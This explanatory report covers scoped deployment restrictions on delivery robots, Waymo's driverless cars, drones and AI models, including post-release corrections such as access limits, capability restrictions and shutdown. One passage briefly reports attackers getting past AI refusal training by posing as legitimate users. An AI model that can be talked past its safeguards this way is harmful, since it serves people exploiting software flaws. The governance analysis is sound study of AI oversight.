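# Limiting AI by place, time and context: scoped deployment restrictions as a tool of governance

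## What is a scoped restriction, and what can it limit?

A scoped deployment restriction, or scoped restriction, is a rule that permits an AI system to operate only while stated conditions hold. A state might allow driverless cars on city streets but not on freeways. An AI company might sell a model to the public but let only security firms it has vetted use the model's hacking abilities.

These rules have no single accepted name. City officials write "conditions of approval" into permits, while people who work on AI models speak of "deployment corrections" or "differential access". The structure is much the same in each case, and it is easiest to see in the rules for the small wheeled robots that now deliver groceries and restaurant meals on sidewalks in some American cities.

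### Six conditions

San Francisco's supervisors passed a law on delivery robots in December 2017. Supervisor Norman Yee first proposed a ban, then settled for permits (Skift, 2017). Under the San Francisco Public Works Code's *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*, companies may run robots on sidewalks only for testing and only with a permit. The permit's conditions fall under six headings: who operates the system, where, when, in what surroundings, for which action and at what scale. The table compares them with a simpler, invented rule for a delivery company named Larkspur.

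| Condition | San Francisco's permit | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A permit holder, with a human operator within 30 feet of the robot | Larkspur, which holds a city license |
| Where | Zones for production, design and repair, outside the city's "high-injury corridors" | Sidewalks in the Harbor district |
| When | Up to 180 days, on dates and at times that the applicant names | 9 a.m. to 8 p.m., until June 30 |
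| Surroundings | Room for people with disabilities to pass, or six feet of effective sidewalk width | At least six feet of clear sidewalk |
| Action | Testing only, at 3 miles per hour or less, with no waste or hazardous cargo | Carrying groceries and meals |
| Scale | Three robots per permit holder, nine in the whole city | Ten robots out at once |

A gate is the component or person that checks the conditions and allows or refuses an action. Larkspur's gate must run all six tests on every trip and refuse any trip that fails even one.

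Suppose a Larkspur robot is due to take groceries down Quay Street, in the Harbor district, at 10:40 on a Tuesday morning in May. With eight feet of sidewalk clear and six robots already out, the trip is allowed.

On Saturday the same robot is scheduled to make the same trip at the same hour, but a market stall has narrowed the walkway to four feet. The gate should block the trip. A gate that checked only the location, time and license would allow it, because all three meet the conditions. Enforcing a condition on surroundings also requires a person or sensor to observe the street.

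The last request comes at noon on Wednesday, for a robot to carry soup along a clear sidewalk. Nothing is wrong with the robot or the trip, but the gate refuses again because ten robots are already out. To apply a limit on scale, the gate needs a count of everything else that is running. If Larkspur ran two gates that did not share a count, they could let out twenty robots between them, even though each gate applied the limit of ten correctly to its own count.

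### What "when" can mean

Larkspur's rule has two time conditions. "9 a.m. to 8 p.m." is a limit on hours of the day that recurs daily, while "until June 30" is the date the rule itself expires. Applicants enter the first kind of limit, as days of the week and hours, on San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025).

Two more senses appear mostly in software. A calendar window is a stretch of dates or a scheduled slot in which an action is allowed. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on supplying AI coding agents with an organization's procedures, gives the example of a procedure that an agent may carry out only during designated maintenance windows. A session limit sets how long a single run may continue before it must stop or restart. It can count prompts or outputs instead of time, as the session resets in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien,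 Ee and Williams, 2023) do.

Mixing these up causes trouble. Say a Larkspur robot sets out at 7:50 p.m. on a 25-minute trip. It satisfies the hours condition when it leaves but breaks it ten minutes later. A gate that checks only at departure will let robots stay out after eight, while one that checks continuously and halts the robot at eight will leave it in the middle of the sidewalk in the dark. The sensible fix is to refuse any trip that can't finish in time, but somebody has to think of that beforehand.

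An expiry date can tighten or loosen control, depending on whether it ends a permission or a restriction. A San Francisco permit lapses after 180 days. The city's public works director may grant two 90-day extensions, for a maximum of 360 days, but a company that wants one must first hand over its test data and describe any safety incidents. If nobody acts, the robots have to stop. By contrast, if nobody renews a temporary cap on how often people may use an AI model, use becomes unlimited again.

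### Pauses, bans and duties

A blanket pause halts all deployment, or all development, of a system or class of systems for every use. Some residents of Chicago, which has run a pilot program for delivery robots under a 2022 scheme, want one. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) described a petition by Josh Robertson, signed by more than 2,350 people, asking the city to pause the program until it released findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. Until the city met those conditions, the robots could not run on any street, at any hour or with any cargo. Alderman Daniel LaSpata chose a scoped restriction instead. He declined to let the companies expand beyond his portion of the 1st Ward, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026).

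A permanent ban on one use prohibits a single action and does not affect others, as with San Francisco's ban on robots carrying hazardous cargo. A duty that applies everywhere, such as reporting, does not prevent any trips. San Francisco's permit holders must send the city their test data every month, along with reports of collisions, malfunctions and public complaints, wherever in the permitted area their robots have been.

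One law can contain all of these. San Francisco's starts with a general prohibition on robots without a permit, adds a scoped permission, bans one kind of cargo within it and requires reporting. The law also shows that a scoped restriction can be close to a ban. It allows only nine robots in the whole city, confined to a few zones and each with a minder within 30 feet. That may be enough for an engineer who wants test data, but it is effectively a ban for a company that wants to sell dinner deliveries, so Yee conceded less than the word "permit" suggests.

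Still, allowing nine robots is different from allowing none. Under a scoped restriction, some operation continues, so the public gets some evidence and bears some risk. Much of the argument over pauses is about whether the evidence justifies the risk.

### Who can impose a limit

Regulators usually impose these restrictions by permit, for driverless cars as well as for delivery robots. Unlike a general law, a permit can be changed for one company without going back to the legislature. San Francisco's director can add conditions, suspend a permit or revoke it, and must revoke it at once if a breach creates a significant risk to public safety. A company that loses its permit this way cannot get another. Cities are still writing such rules. *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that possible new rules there included limits on speed,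 idling and where the robots can operate.

In San Francisco, the director can ask the City Attorney to sue for an injunction, with civil penalties of up to $500 a day. Administrative fines can reach $1,000 a day for each violation. These sums are small for a robotics company, so losing the permit is surely the more serious threat.

Developers can build a limit into the product without waiting for a law. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading AI companies as converging on selective access for the models best at hacking, with a "trusted-access" program at OpenAI and one pending at Anthropic. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a graded version called differential access. Developers would promote low-risk cyber abilities widely, manage the distribution of medium-risk ones, and deny high-risk ones by default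 to everyone but selected defenders. Companies can set up such limits quickly, but they can also drop them quickly if they change their minds.

Customers, who come last in the chain, also have to set limits. When a vendor restricts access, it has normally decided which companies get in. TechRadar's *The waitlist is not the control* points out that this does not settle who inside a customer's company can access the model from day to day. The customer has to decide that, by contract or configuration. A hospital might buy a model on terms that confine it to scheduling. A software firm might configure its agents along the lines of *Knowledge Activation*, where a procedure can specify a required role, a point at which a human must approve the next step, and a "blast radius", the largest effect the procedure may have.

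### The vocabulary for AI models

Much of the language for limiting AI models after release goes back to the 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, who were then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They wanted to know what a developer should do on finding that a model already in public use was more dangerous than its tests had suggested. Their answer borrows from incident response in cybersecurity, and at its center is a list of five kinds of correction:

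- User-based restrictions block particular people or groups, or shut out everyone who is not on an approved list.
- Access frequency limits cap the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of end users, or of applications that run on the model.
- Capability restrictions remove part of what the model can do. A developer can shorten the text it can take into account at once, stop customers from training it further, or filter out answers that look like malware or viral genomes.
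- Use case restrictions forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to destroying it, and includes a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it.

The paper credits much of this list to earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues, also from 2023. The list fits the six conditions fairly well. Limits on users are about who, limits on frequency are about scale, and limits on capabilities and uses are about the action. Place has no category of its own and appears only in a footnote about OpenAI blocking users in Italy. Time of day doesn't appear at all. These gaps are understandable for a service that people can use online from anywhere at any time.

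The categories also overlap, because a limit on how much a model is used can also limit what it can do. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Under the old cap, software agents built on the model stalled several minutes into each hour, which made them nearly useless. With the higher cap they work, and someone soon uses them to destabilize a small country's government. The company then restores the old cap for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services.

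These restrictions depend on the developer still controlling access, for instance because customers send their requests to the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues consider them largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download and run.

The paper also argues that limits get harder to impose as people come to depend on a model. As more customers adopt it, and use it for more sensitive work, a restriction disrupts more of that work, and customers, shareholders and possibly regulators push back. The paper offers a graded list largely because a developer that can restrict one feature, or one group of users, can act without breaking everybody's software. It also recommends that developers reserve the right to impose corrections in their customer contracts, and that they have customers in critical fields keep a fallback ready.

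The argument is plausible, but the paper's evidence is indirect. In its two examples, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because of its fabrications. Both companies acted before many people had built anything on the models, so the examples show only that withdrawal is easy when nobody depends on a model, which is half of the claim.

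A scoped restriction also does not prevent people from coming to depend on the system it limits. Chicago's pilot program for delivery robots is due to end in May 2027. In December 2026, one of its operators extended service to three more neighborhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. If those residents get used to the robots, the city will find it harder to let the program end.

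*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) revisited the five categories and found open questions of feasibility in every one. Nobody had a good method for shutting down a model without disrupting the services that rely on it. Altering a model in place also meant that researchers could not reproduce earlier results. Limits on use faced a more basic difficulty because many abilities are dual-use. The same request for help in finding a software flaw may come from someone who wants to patch it or someone who wants to exploit it. Developers trained models to refuse malicious requests, but attackers got around the training by posing as legitimate users. The obvious remedy was to make users prove who they were before the model would help, for example as certified security professionals, but the paper described such schemes as hypothetical.

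That part of the list is out of date, because vetted access had become a commercial strategy by June 2026, as the Axios report shows. Other parts have dated less. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates the technical readiness of tools for monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits on models in use. It reports that engineers still propose mechanisms without placing them in any scheme of governance, while policy scholars propose obligations without examining the mechanisms needed to carry them out.

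### Two questions for any limit

A scoped restriction can fail to prevent a harm if it limits the wrong thing. In 2026, a cluster of delivery robots clogged a Chicago sidewalk. The operator, Coco, blamed a deployment error that had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Limiting the robots to certain streets would not have prevented this, because the problem was the number of robots in one spot. Rules for AI models can have similar gaps. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal obligations apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders. They may not cover a model that the company uses only in-house, perhaps with wider permissions than any customer would get.

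San Francisco made a fair attempt to check whether companies keep to its limits on robots. Every robot carries a unique identifier, the permit holder gives the city location data each month, and city staff may watch at least one test session during the life of the permit. But apart from that visit and any reports from passers-by, the city's evidence comes from the company being restricted.

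## How do limits on roads, hours and weather work for driverless cars?

A delivery robot in San Francisco must have a human operator within 30 feet, but a driverless taxi there has nobody at the wheel, and the operating company's nearest employee may be miles away. California therefore requires the company to describe in writing the conditions its cars can handle, and makes that description part of the permit.

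Engineers and regulators call the description of a driverless car's operating limits an operational design domain, or ODD. California's regulations define it as the domain in which an automated system "is designed to properly operate", including the area, the type of road, the range of speeds, the weather and whether it is day or night. The manufacturer writes the ODD and the state approves it.

### What an ODD contains

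Waymo is a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out in full the operational design domain (ODD) that California approved in November 2025.

| Condition | What Waymo's ODD allows |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | Any speed limit |
| Time of day | All hours |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no widespread snow or ice on the road |
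| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |

These limits are very loose. In practice, only the map and the snow clause restrict where and when a Waymo car may drive. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions Waymo cars swarming suburbs, a problem much like the cluster of delivery robots on the Chicago sidewalk. Nothing in the ODD would prevent this, since it doesn't limit how many cars may operate.

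An operational design domain (ODD) is a company's claim that its cars can drive competently under certain conditions. Waymo told the state that its cars could drive on freeways, and the state accepted the claim. A car can be well inside its ODD and still meet something it can't cope with, as happened repeatedly in 2026.

Waymo also sets narrower limits of its own, which it calls operating parameters. It can tighten or loosen these without a new permit as long as it stays inside the ODD, and a change can apply to some or all of its cars, at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather. California had approved an ODD that included freeways by March 2025, but Waymo's own limits kept it from offering the public freeway rides until that November.

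### What the car does at the edge

When a Waymo car meets conditions outside its operating parameters, its software is supposed to bring it to a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over somewhere safe and stopping. If a trained driver is on board, the software also alerts the driver, who may take over and continue the trip.

The company can enforce some limits before the car moves. The app can refuse trips to addresses outside the approved area, and the route planner can leave out freeways if they are off limits. The software can enforce a limit on hours with just a clock. Snow, floodwater and traffic cones are harder to handle because the car has to detect them on the way.

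Suppose a car sets off in cold rain, which its ODD allows, and the rain turns to snow. Twenty minutes later the road is white and the car should not be driving. It left its ODD at some point during those twenty minutes, but the permit's word "widespread" is too vague to determine when. Waymo's engineers have to define that word as something the software can measure, and if they set the threshold too high, the car will keep driving when it should stop.

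The safe stop also depends on the car detecting its situation correctly. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the closure won't trigger a stop.

In its reasons for new rules on driverless trucks, the California DMV (2025) pointed out that police or highway staff may have to send a truck off a closed freeway and onto a detour. If the detour is outside the truck's ODD, obeying the officer would break the permit. The agency suggested that the truck might need to go to a minimal risk condition instead, which is safe for the truck but does little to help an officer clear the road.

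### How California divides the work

In California, two state agencies regulate driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a driverless car may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies that carry passengers for hire, decides whether a company may use the car to run a taxi service.

The California DMV makes an operational design domain (ODD) binding through its permit. Under its regulations, a manufacturer may not deploy an autonomous vehicle on public roads until the department has approved its application. Changing the operational parameters later requires a separate application, so a company must apply again to add a city.

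The company may then need approval from the CPUC as well. In November 2025 the DMV let Waymo expand into more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and use a new vehicle called the Ojai. In January 2026 Waymo asked the CPUC to approve a passenger safety plan revised to reflect these changes. The plan includes how riders get help, what happens when a trip breaks down and how the company trains first responders. Anyone may file a protest within 20 days, and the plan takes effect only when the commission's staff approve it in writing. In the previous round, the CPUC gave its approval about six weeks after the DMV did.

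The division has some logic, but it means that one agency is responsible for the passenger safety plan while the DMV is mostly responsible for the danger to everyone else on the road. The freeway incidents of 2026 mainly threatened construction workers, so it was the DMV's job to deal with them.

The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. A background paper for the California State Assembly (2026) called them the most significant update since the department first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The rules opened the state to autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds but, as the law firm Covington (2026) noted, did not change the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis.

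According to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026), the new rules also require manufacturers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

This requirement is easy to meet for a light vehicle. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so even if the average ride were only a mile long, its fleet would cover 50,000 miles in less than a day. Testing over that distance should expose a car that drives badly in general, but it is much less likely to expose one that drives well except when a lane is closed. A later section discusses how many miles without incident would be enough.

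### Waymo on the freeway

The trouble with closed lanes began in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone in one incident on April 11 and five on April 19. Waymo reported these incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation learned of closures and responded to them.

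Road crews had planned the Phoenix closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have used their locations and dates to keep its cars away. That approach would have been harder to apply on May 18, when seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

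The next day, Waymo again restricted freeway driving, taking its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to SFist (2026). In June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. This kind of recall is a software update, so no car has to visit a garage. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had driven into a zone.

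Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on June 25. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July, perhaps because the cars first returned without passengers.

Despite the fix, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 6, Waymo changed its software again so the cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

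The DMV described an incident with three cars on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, which is surely the one in the recall report. The report dates it to November 9, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives November 5, before the cars would have had the new software. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, published on November 17, says it happened "last week", which fits November 9. If that date is right, the latest fix failed within three days.

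The other incident the DMV cited involved a traffic break, in which police cars hold back traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. On Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to overtake the California Highway Patrol cars doing this. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A video of the encounter spread widely.

On November 11 the California DMV changed Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars could still drive on city streets, and Waymo could still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

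The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned how its cars follow an officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and Waymo had finished the update for that recall on November 6. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and had no permanent remedy yet, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported. Rivers put the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488. On November 30 Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

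### What changed in November

Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways, in whole or in part, in April and in May. Both times it chose the limit, decided that its own fix was good enough and lifted the limit, and its cars later drove into closed lanes again. The DMV's order covers much the same California roads as Waymo's pause in May, but Waymo can't lift the order alone.

To get the order lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD. The order has no expiry date, so if nobody acts, the cars stay off the freeway. This is sensible for a hazard that has come back after several repairs. The order's weaknesses are that the DMV has not said publicly how much evidence would be enough, and that most of the evidence will presumably come from Waymo.

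The exception for cars with a specialist on board is important because a complete ban on freeway testing would have cut off the best source of the evidence needed to lift the ban. With a specialist in the car, Waymo can still test whether new software stays out of closed lanes, and the specialist can brake if it doesn't.

The cars were barred from all freeways, although the hazard was a few closed lanes. Waymo was already trying to keep its cars out of construction zones, but they still entered some because they did not reliably recognize the zones or give them enough weight. A car can stay off freeways without recognizing construction zones, because its route planner only has to avoid certain roads on a map. Restrictions often have to be wider than the hazard for this reason, as a later section explains.

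California's new rules let emergency officials draw a geofence, a boundary on a map that a vehicle's position can be checked against, and direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, a company that breaches the geofence can have its permit restricted or suspended, and companies must also answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds.

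This should work well for a house fire or a crash, which stays in one place. It seems less suited to a traffic break on a freeway, where the police cars are moving. A boundary drawn around them would soon be in the wrong place, and a car at freeway speed travels about two miles in two minutes.

### A good average and a local hazard

Waymo has often answered criticism by citing its overall safety record. By the company's own figures, its driverless cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as Potter reported. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

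Even if these figures are exactly right, they are consistent with everything the DMV said about freeways. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 72 injury crashes in 100 million miles. If human drivers have four per million miles on every kind of road, they would have had 400 over the same distance, so the fleet has 82% fewer. But if 20 of the fleet's 72 crashes happened in a single million miles driven near freeway roadworks, its injury crash rate there is five times that of human drivers.

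Nothing suggests that Waymo's real numbers look like this. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in October and November. But that is another reason the average can't show whether the cars handle work zones safely. An injury-crash statistic doesn't change when a car drives through a work zone and happens to miss everybody. The DMV was acting on near misses, which made more sense than waiting until a car hit a worker.

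Using the average to defend freeway driving has another problem. Waymo said in its January letter that the human benchmarks in its safety comparison were for surface streets. Its freeway rides were then only about two months old. The comparison is therefore good evidence about city streets, where the DMV let the cars stay, but weaker evidence about freeways.

Waymo has a fair point that the order has drawbacks. Some trips will now take longer, and some passengers will presumably take the freeway in a car with a human driver instead. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on open freeways, the order will cause some crashes as well as prevent some. Working out which effect is larger would require freeway crash rates for both Waymo and human drivers, with roadworks counted separately, and the company's headline figure doesn't provide these.

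Halting the whole service would have been much harder to defend, because it would have stopped half a million rides a week to deal with a fault that appeared on one kind of road. Nearly all the evidence on those rides is favorable.

### Weather limits and floods

Waymo's Californian ODD allows driving in all rain, but in spring 2026 the company had to add weather limits because of flooded roads. According to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop, even if the water was too deep to drive through.

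Waymo had no permanent fix at first, so as an interim remedy it tightened its weather-related limits on where and when cars could operate, and updated their maps. All the affected vehicles had these changes by April 20, according to NHTSA. But in May, a day before it pulled its cars off freeways, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. SFist linked the suspension to cars driving into flooded areas.

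The company was using a limit to make up for an ability its cars lacked, just as it did on freeways. But weather is a much worse basis for a limit, because rain only makes flooding more likely, while whether a road is a freeway is clear and doesn't change from day to day. A well-drained street may be safe in heavy rain. Water can also stay in an underpass for hours after the rain stops, so a limit tied to rainfall could end too early. Maps of flood-prone places help a little. Suspending service across a whole city when the forecast is bad enough is crude but reliable.

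### Keeping cars away at school hours

Waymo's ODD has no limit on hours, but a school district in Texas asked for one. In many circumstances a driver must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for a bus, then set off again before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm.

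Waymo updated the software on November 17, 2025, and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. The Austin Independent School District then told NHTSA that there had been five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the updates. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district wanted the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

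In principle, this is one of the easiest limits in the section to enforce. Schools have fixed locations and published hours, so a gate needs only a clock, a school calendar and a map. It works whether or not the car's software can handle school buses correctly. It would also restrict the cars very little, since they could still drive everywhere else during those periods and near schools for the rest of the day.

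The district's request would not have covered the whole hazard, because school buses pick up many children on residential streets far from any school, and a car that fails to wait for a bus is just as dangerous there. To cover those stops, Waymo would have to obtain the bus routes and keep its cars off them as the buses came through, or stop driving over a much larger area for a few hours each school day. The request would still have protected children on the streets where they are most concentrated, and it did not depend on another software fix working.

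In November 2026, a year after Waymo's update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles, and most of the violations that prompted it happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

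## How are drones limited to places, times and missions?

A driverless car can be limited to a list of roads, but small drones don't need roads, so regulators limit them by dividing up the air, using a map that already existed for airplanes. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies this map to small drones flown for work through a set of rules called Part 107. Hobbyists fly under a separate exception, with an easier test and many of the same limits.

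### One flight near an airport

Suppose a roofer wants to use a drone to photograph a church two miles from a regional airport. Over most of the country, she could fly up to 400 feet without asking permission. But this airport has a control tower. Under the FAA's *Section 6. 14 CFR Part 107, sUAS Operations*, she needs prior authorization to fly in Class B, C or D airspace, which surrounds airports from the busiest down to the smaller ones with a tower. She also needs it in Class E airspace where that class reaches the ground around an airport.

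The roofer applies through an app. The FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)* describes the automated system behind it, which covers 726 airports. She enters a time, place and height, and software checks her request against the FAA's maps and current restrictions, usually answering almost at once. The maps divide the area around the airport into squares, each with its own height limit. If the limit over the church is 100 feet, she can get automatic approval to photograph the roof from 90 feet.

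Getting approval to photograph the steeple from 150 feet takes longer. According to the FAA's *Part 107 Airspace Authorizations*, the pilot must submit any request to fly above a square's ceiling at least 72 hours ahead, and an air traffic manager must review it. The FAA said that staff used to handle every request by hand and approval could take weeks. With the automated system, they can spend their time on the harder cases.

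The roofer must also check for temporary flight restrictions. The FAA's *Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)* explains that these close an area for a limited time, for example around a wildfire, a hurricane or a major sporting event. The FAA's *Stadiums and Sporting Events* describes a standing restriction for stadiums, which prohibits drones within three nautical miles of certain events, including top-division college football games. The restriction starts an hour before the scheduled time, so if a game near the church kicks off at seven, she has to land by six.

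On a Saturday without a game, a drone pilot could keep flying after dark if she had the right training and her drone had a flashing light visible for three miles. Throughout the flight, the drone must also broadcast its identity, its position and the position of its pilot or launch point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up this broadcast, called Remote ID.

None of these rules physically stops the drone. The roofer can take off even if the app denies permission, or without opening the app.

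### How well pilots keep to the limits

*Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded study by the research alliance ASSURE, gives some idea of how often pilots might be doing this. The researchers placed Remote ID receivers near airports and tried to match the flights they detected to automated approvals. They found no match for 81% of detected flights near the airport in Columbus, Indiana, 68% in Terre Haute and 47% in Daytona Beach.

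These figures don't show that most pilots were breaking the law, because the FAA also grants permission by other routes that the researchers couldn't see. But the researchers found that 48% of the Daytona Beach flights went above the ceiling for their square. The true number of flights was probably higher, since the receivers could detect only drones that were broadcasting. In April 2025, only about half of the drone registrations for Part 107 flying listed Remote ID equipment, as did under a third of recreational registrations.

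The study covered one temporary restriction, during a VIP visit to Indianapolis in July 2024. The receivers picked up two drones inside the closed area. The researchers suspected that one belonged to the police, who may have had permission, but the other had a poor view of the protected site and didn't look like part of a security operation. Remote ID data gave the drones' locations but not whether either was allowed to be there.

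Pilots can't follow a limit if they can't find out where it applies. In January 2026, the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet laterally and 1,000 feet above certain federal vehicles, including moving ones. Autonomy Global's *FAA Replaces Controversial Roving Drone TFR NOTAM After Legal Challenge* pointed out that some of the vehicles were unmarked and that no flight-planning tool tracked them. A pilot could take off legally and be inside a forbidden zone a minute later because a van had turned the corner. The agency could hardly have published the vehicles' positions, since that would have shown attackers where they were. It dropped the blanket ban in April (DroneXL, 2026).

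### From night waivers to a standing rule

Until 2021, Part 107 pilots needed a waiver to fly at night and had to explain in their applications how they would do it safely. The FAA granted thousands of these waivers and cited their safety record when it replaced them with a standing rule that April. The rule required all Part 107 pilots flying at night to have a light on the drone and training in night flying, as the FAA had routinely required of waiver holders. In October, pilots gained access to near-instant approval for night flights close to airports, according to the FAA's *Night Authorization Available for Part 107 Drone Pilots* (2021).

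The FAA's approach is a good way to relax a time limit. It let a restricted group fly at night, watched what happened, and kept the precautions when it admitted everyone else. The evidence had a weakness, because pilots willing to write a safety case are probably more careful than average. ASSURE found that more than 80% of flights still took place in daylight under the new rule.

### Flying out of sight

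Part 107 pilots normally have to keep the drone in sight. This limits how far the drone can fly, and the pilot's eyes are the main protection against hitting another aircraft. A company that wants to deliver packages across a city needs special permission to fly drones out of the pilot's sight.

A proposed rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), it was still not final on December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline. The White House office that reviews regulations had been considering it since July 10.

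The main dispute is over right of way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would sometimes have to yield to drones, except in the busiest airspace, over the most densely populated areas, or when arriving at or leaving airports. The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

The pilot of a small plane probably couldn't reliably yield to a drone. In *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), a Forest Service pilot compares drones to birds that flash in front of a car, and says pilots don't see them until they are right in front of the plane. The proposal would work much better if every aircraft broadcast its position, but then the rule about yielding to drones would rarely be needed.

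### Warnings and lockouts

European Union member states define geographical zones where drones are banned, need permission or must meet certain conditions, and publish them in a common digital format. Drones in the EU's classes C1 to C3, which include many consumer models, must have a "geo-awareness" function that lets the pilot load these zones and warns her if the drone is about to breach one. The function must also warn her when the drone's positioning is too poor for it to work.

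Unlike a warning, a lockout prevents the pilot from choosing to fly in a forbidden zone. Before take-off, the drone's software compares its position with a stored map and won't start the motors if the drone is inside such a zone. If the drone reaches a boundary in flight, the software can make it hover there, since cutting the motors would endanger anyone underneath. EU rules allow manufacturers to add a lockout but don't require one.

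The choice between a warning and a lockout depends partly on which pilots cause the trouble. Avitt describes those who fly near wildfires as "criminal, careless or clueless". A warning should help the clueless, who don't know they are in a restricted area. A lockout also stops the careless, who would dismiss the warning and fly anyway. Neither does much to stop a determined criminal, who can buy a drone without a lockout or feed the drone a false position signal.

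Lockouts also stop people who are allowed to fly. If the stored map is wrong, or a police force has permission that isn't recorded in the software, somebody has to unlock the drone before it can take off. A mistaken warning would delay the same pilot by a few seconds.

### What happened when DJI dropped its lockouts

DJI, a Chinese company, made most of the drones that ASSURE detected. It introduced its geofencing system in 2013, when there were few formal rules for drones. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) reported that DJI updated the system in 2015 after a series of close calls with airliners. Because DJI geofenced its drones voluntarily, it could also stop doing so.

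On January 13, 2025, DJI began replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with "enhanced warning zones". It had already made the change in the United Kingdom and several EU countries in 2024. American pilots now see an alert in the app, but the software no longer stops them from flying in those zones.

DJI argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and that none of them had made geofencing mandatory in more than a decade. It also complained that a pilot who got instant permission from the FAA, even one working for a rescue service, could then have to wait for DJI's staff to review a second application by hand. DJI's zones did not always match the FAA's. DJI's policy head estimated that about half of American urban areas lie in controlled airspace, according to DroneXL (2025), so even a routine roof inspection could need both approvals.

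These are good reasons to fix the map and speed up the unlocking, but weaker reasons to remove the lockouts everywhere. DJI could have kept them around runways and wildfires, and unlocked a drone automatically whenever the FAA approved a flight. DJI described the system as a tool for education and not for enforcement, but it did enforce restrictions by preventing drones from taking off.

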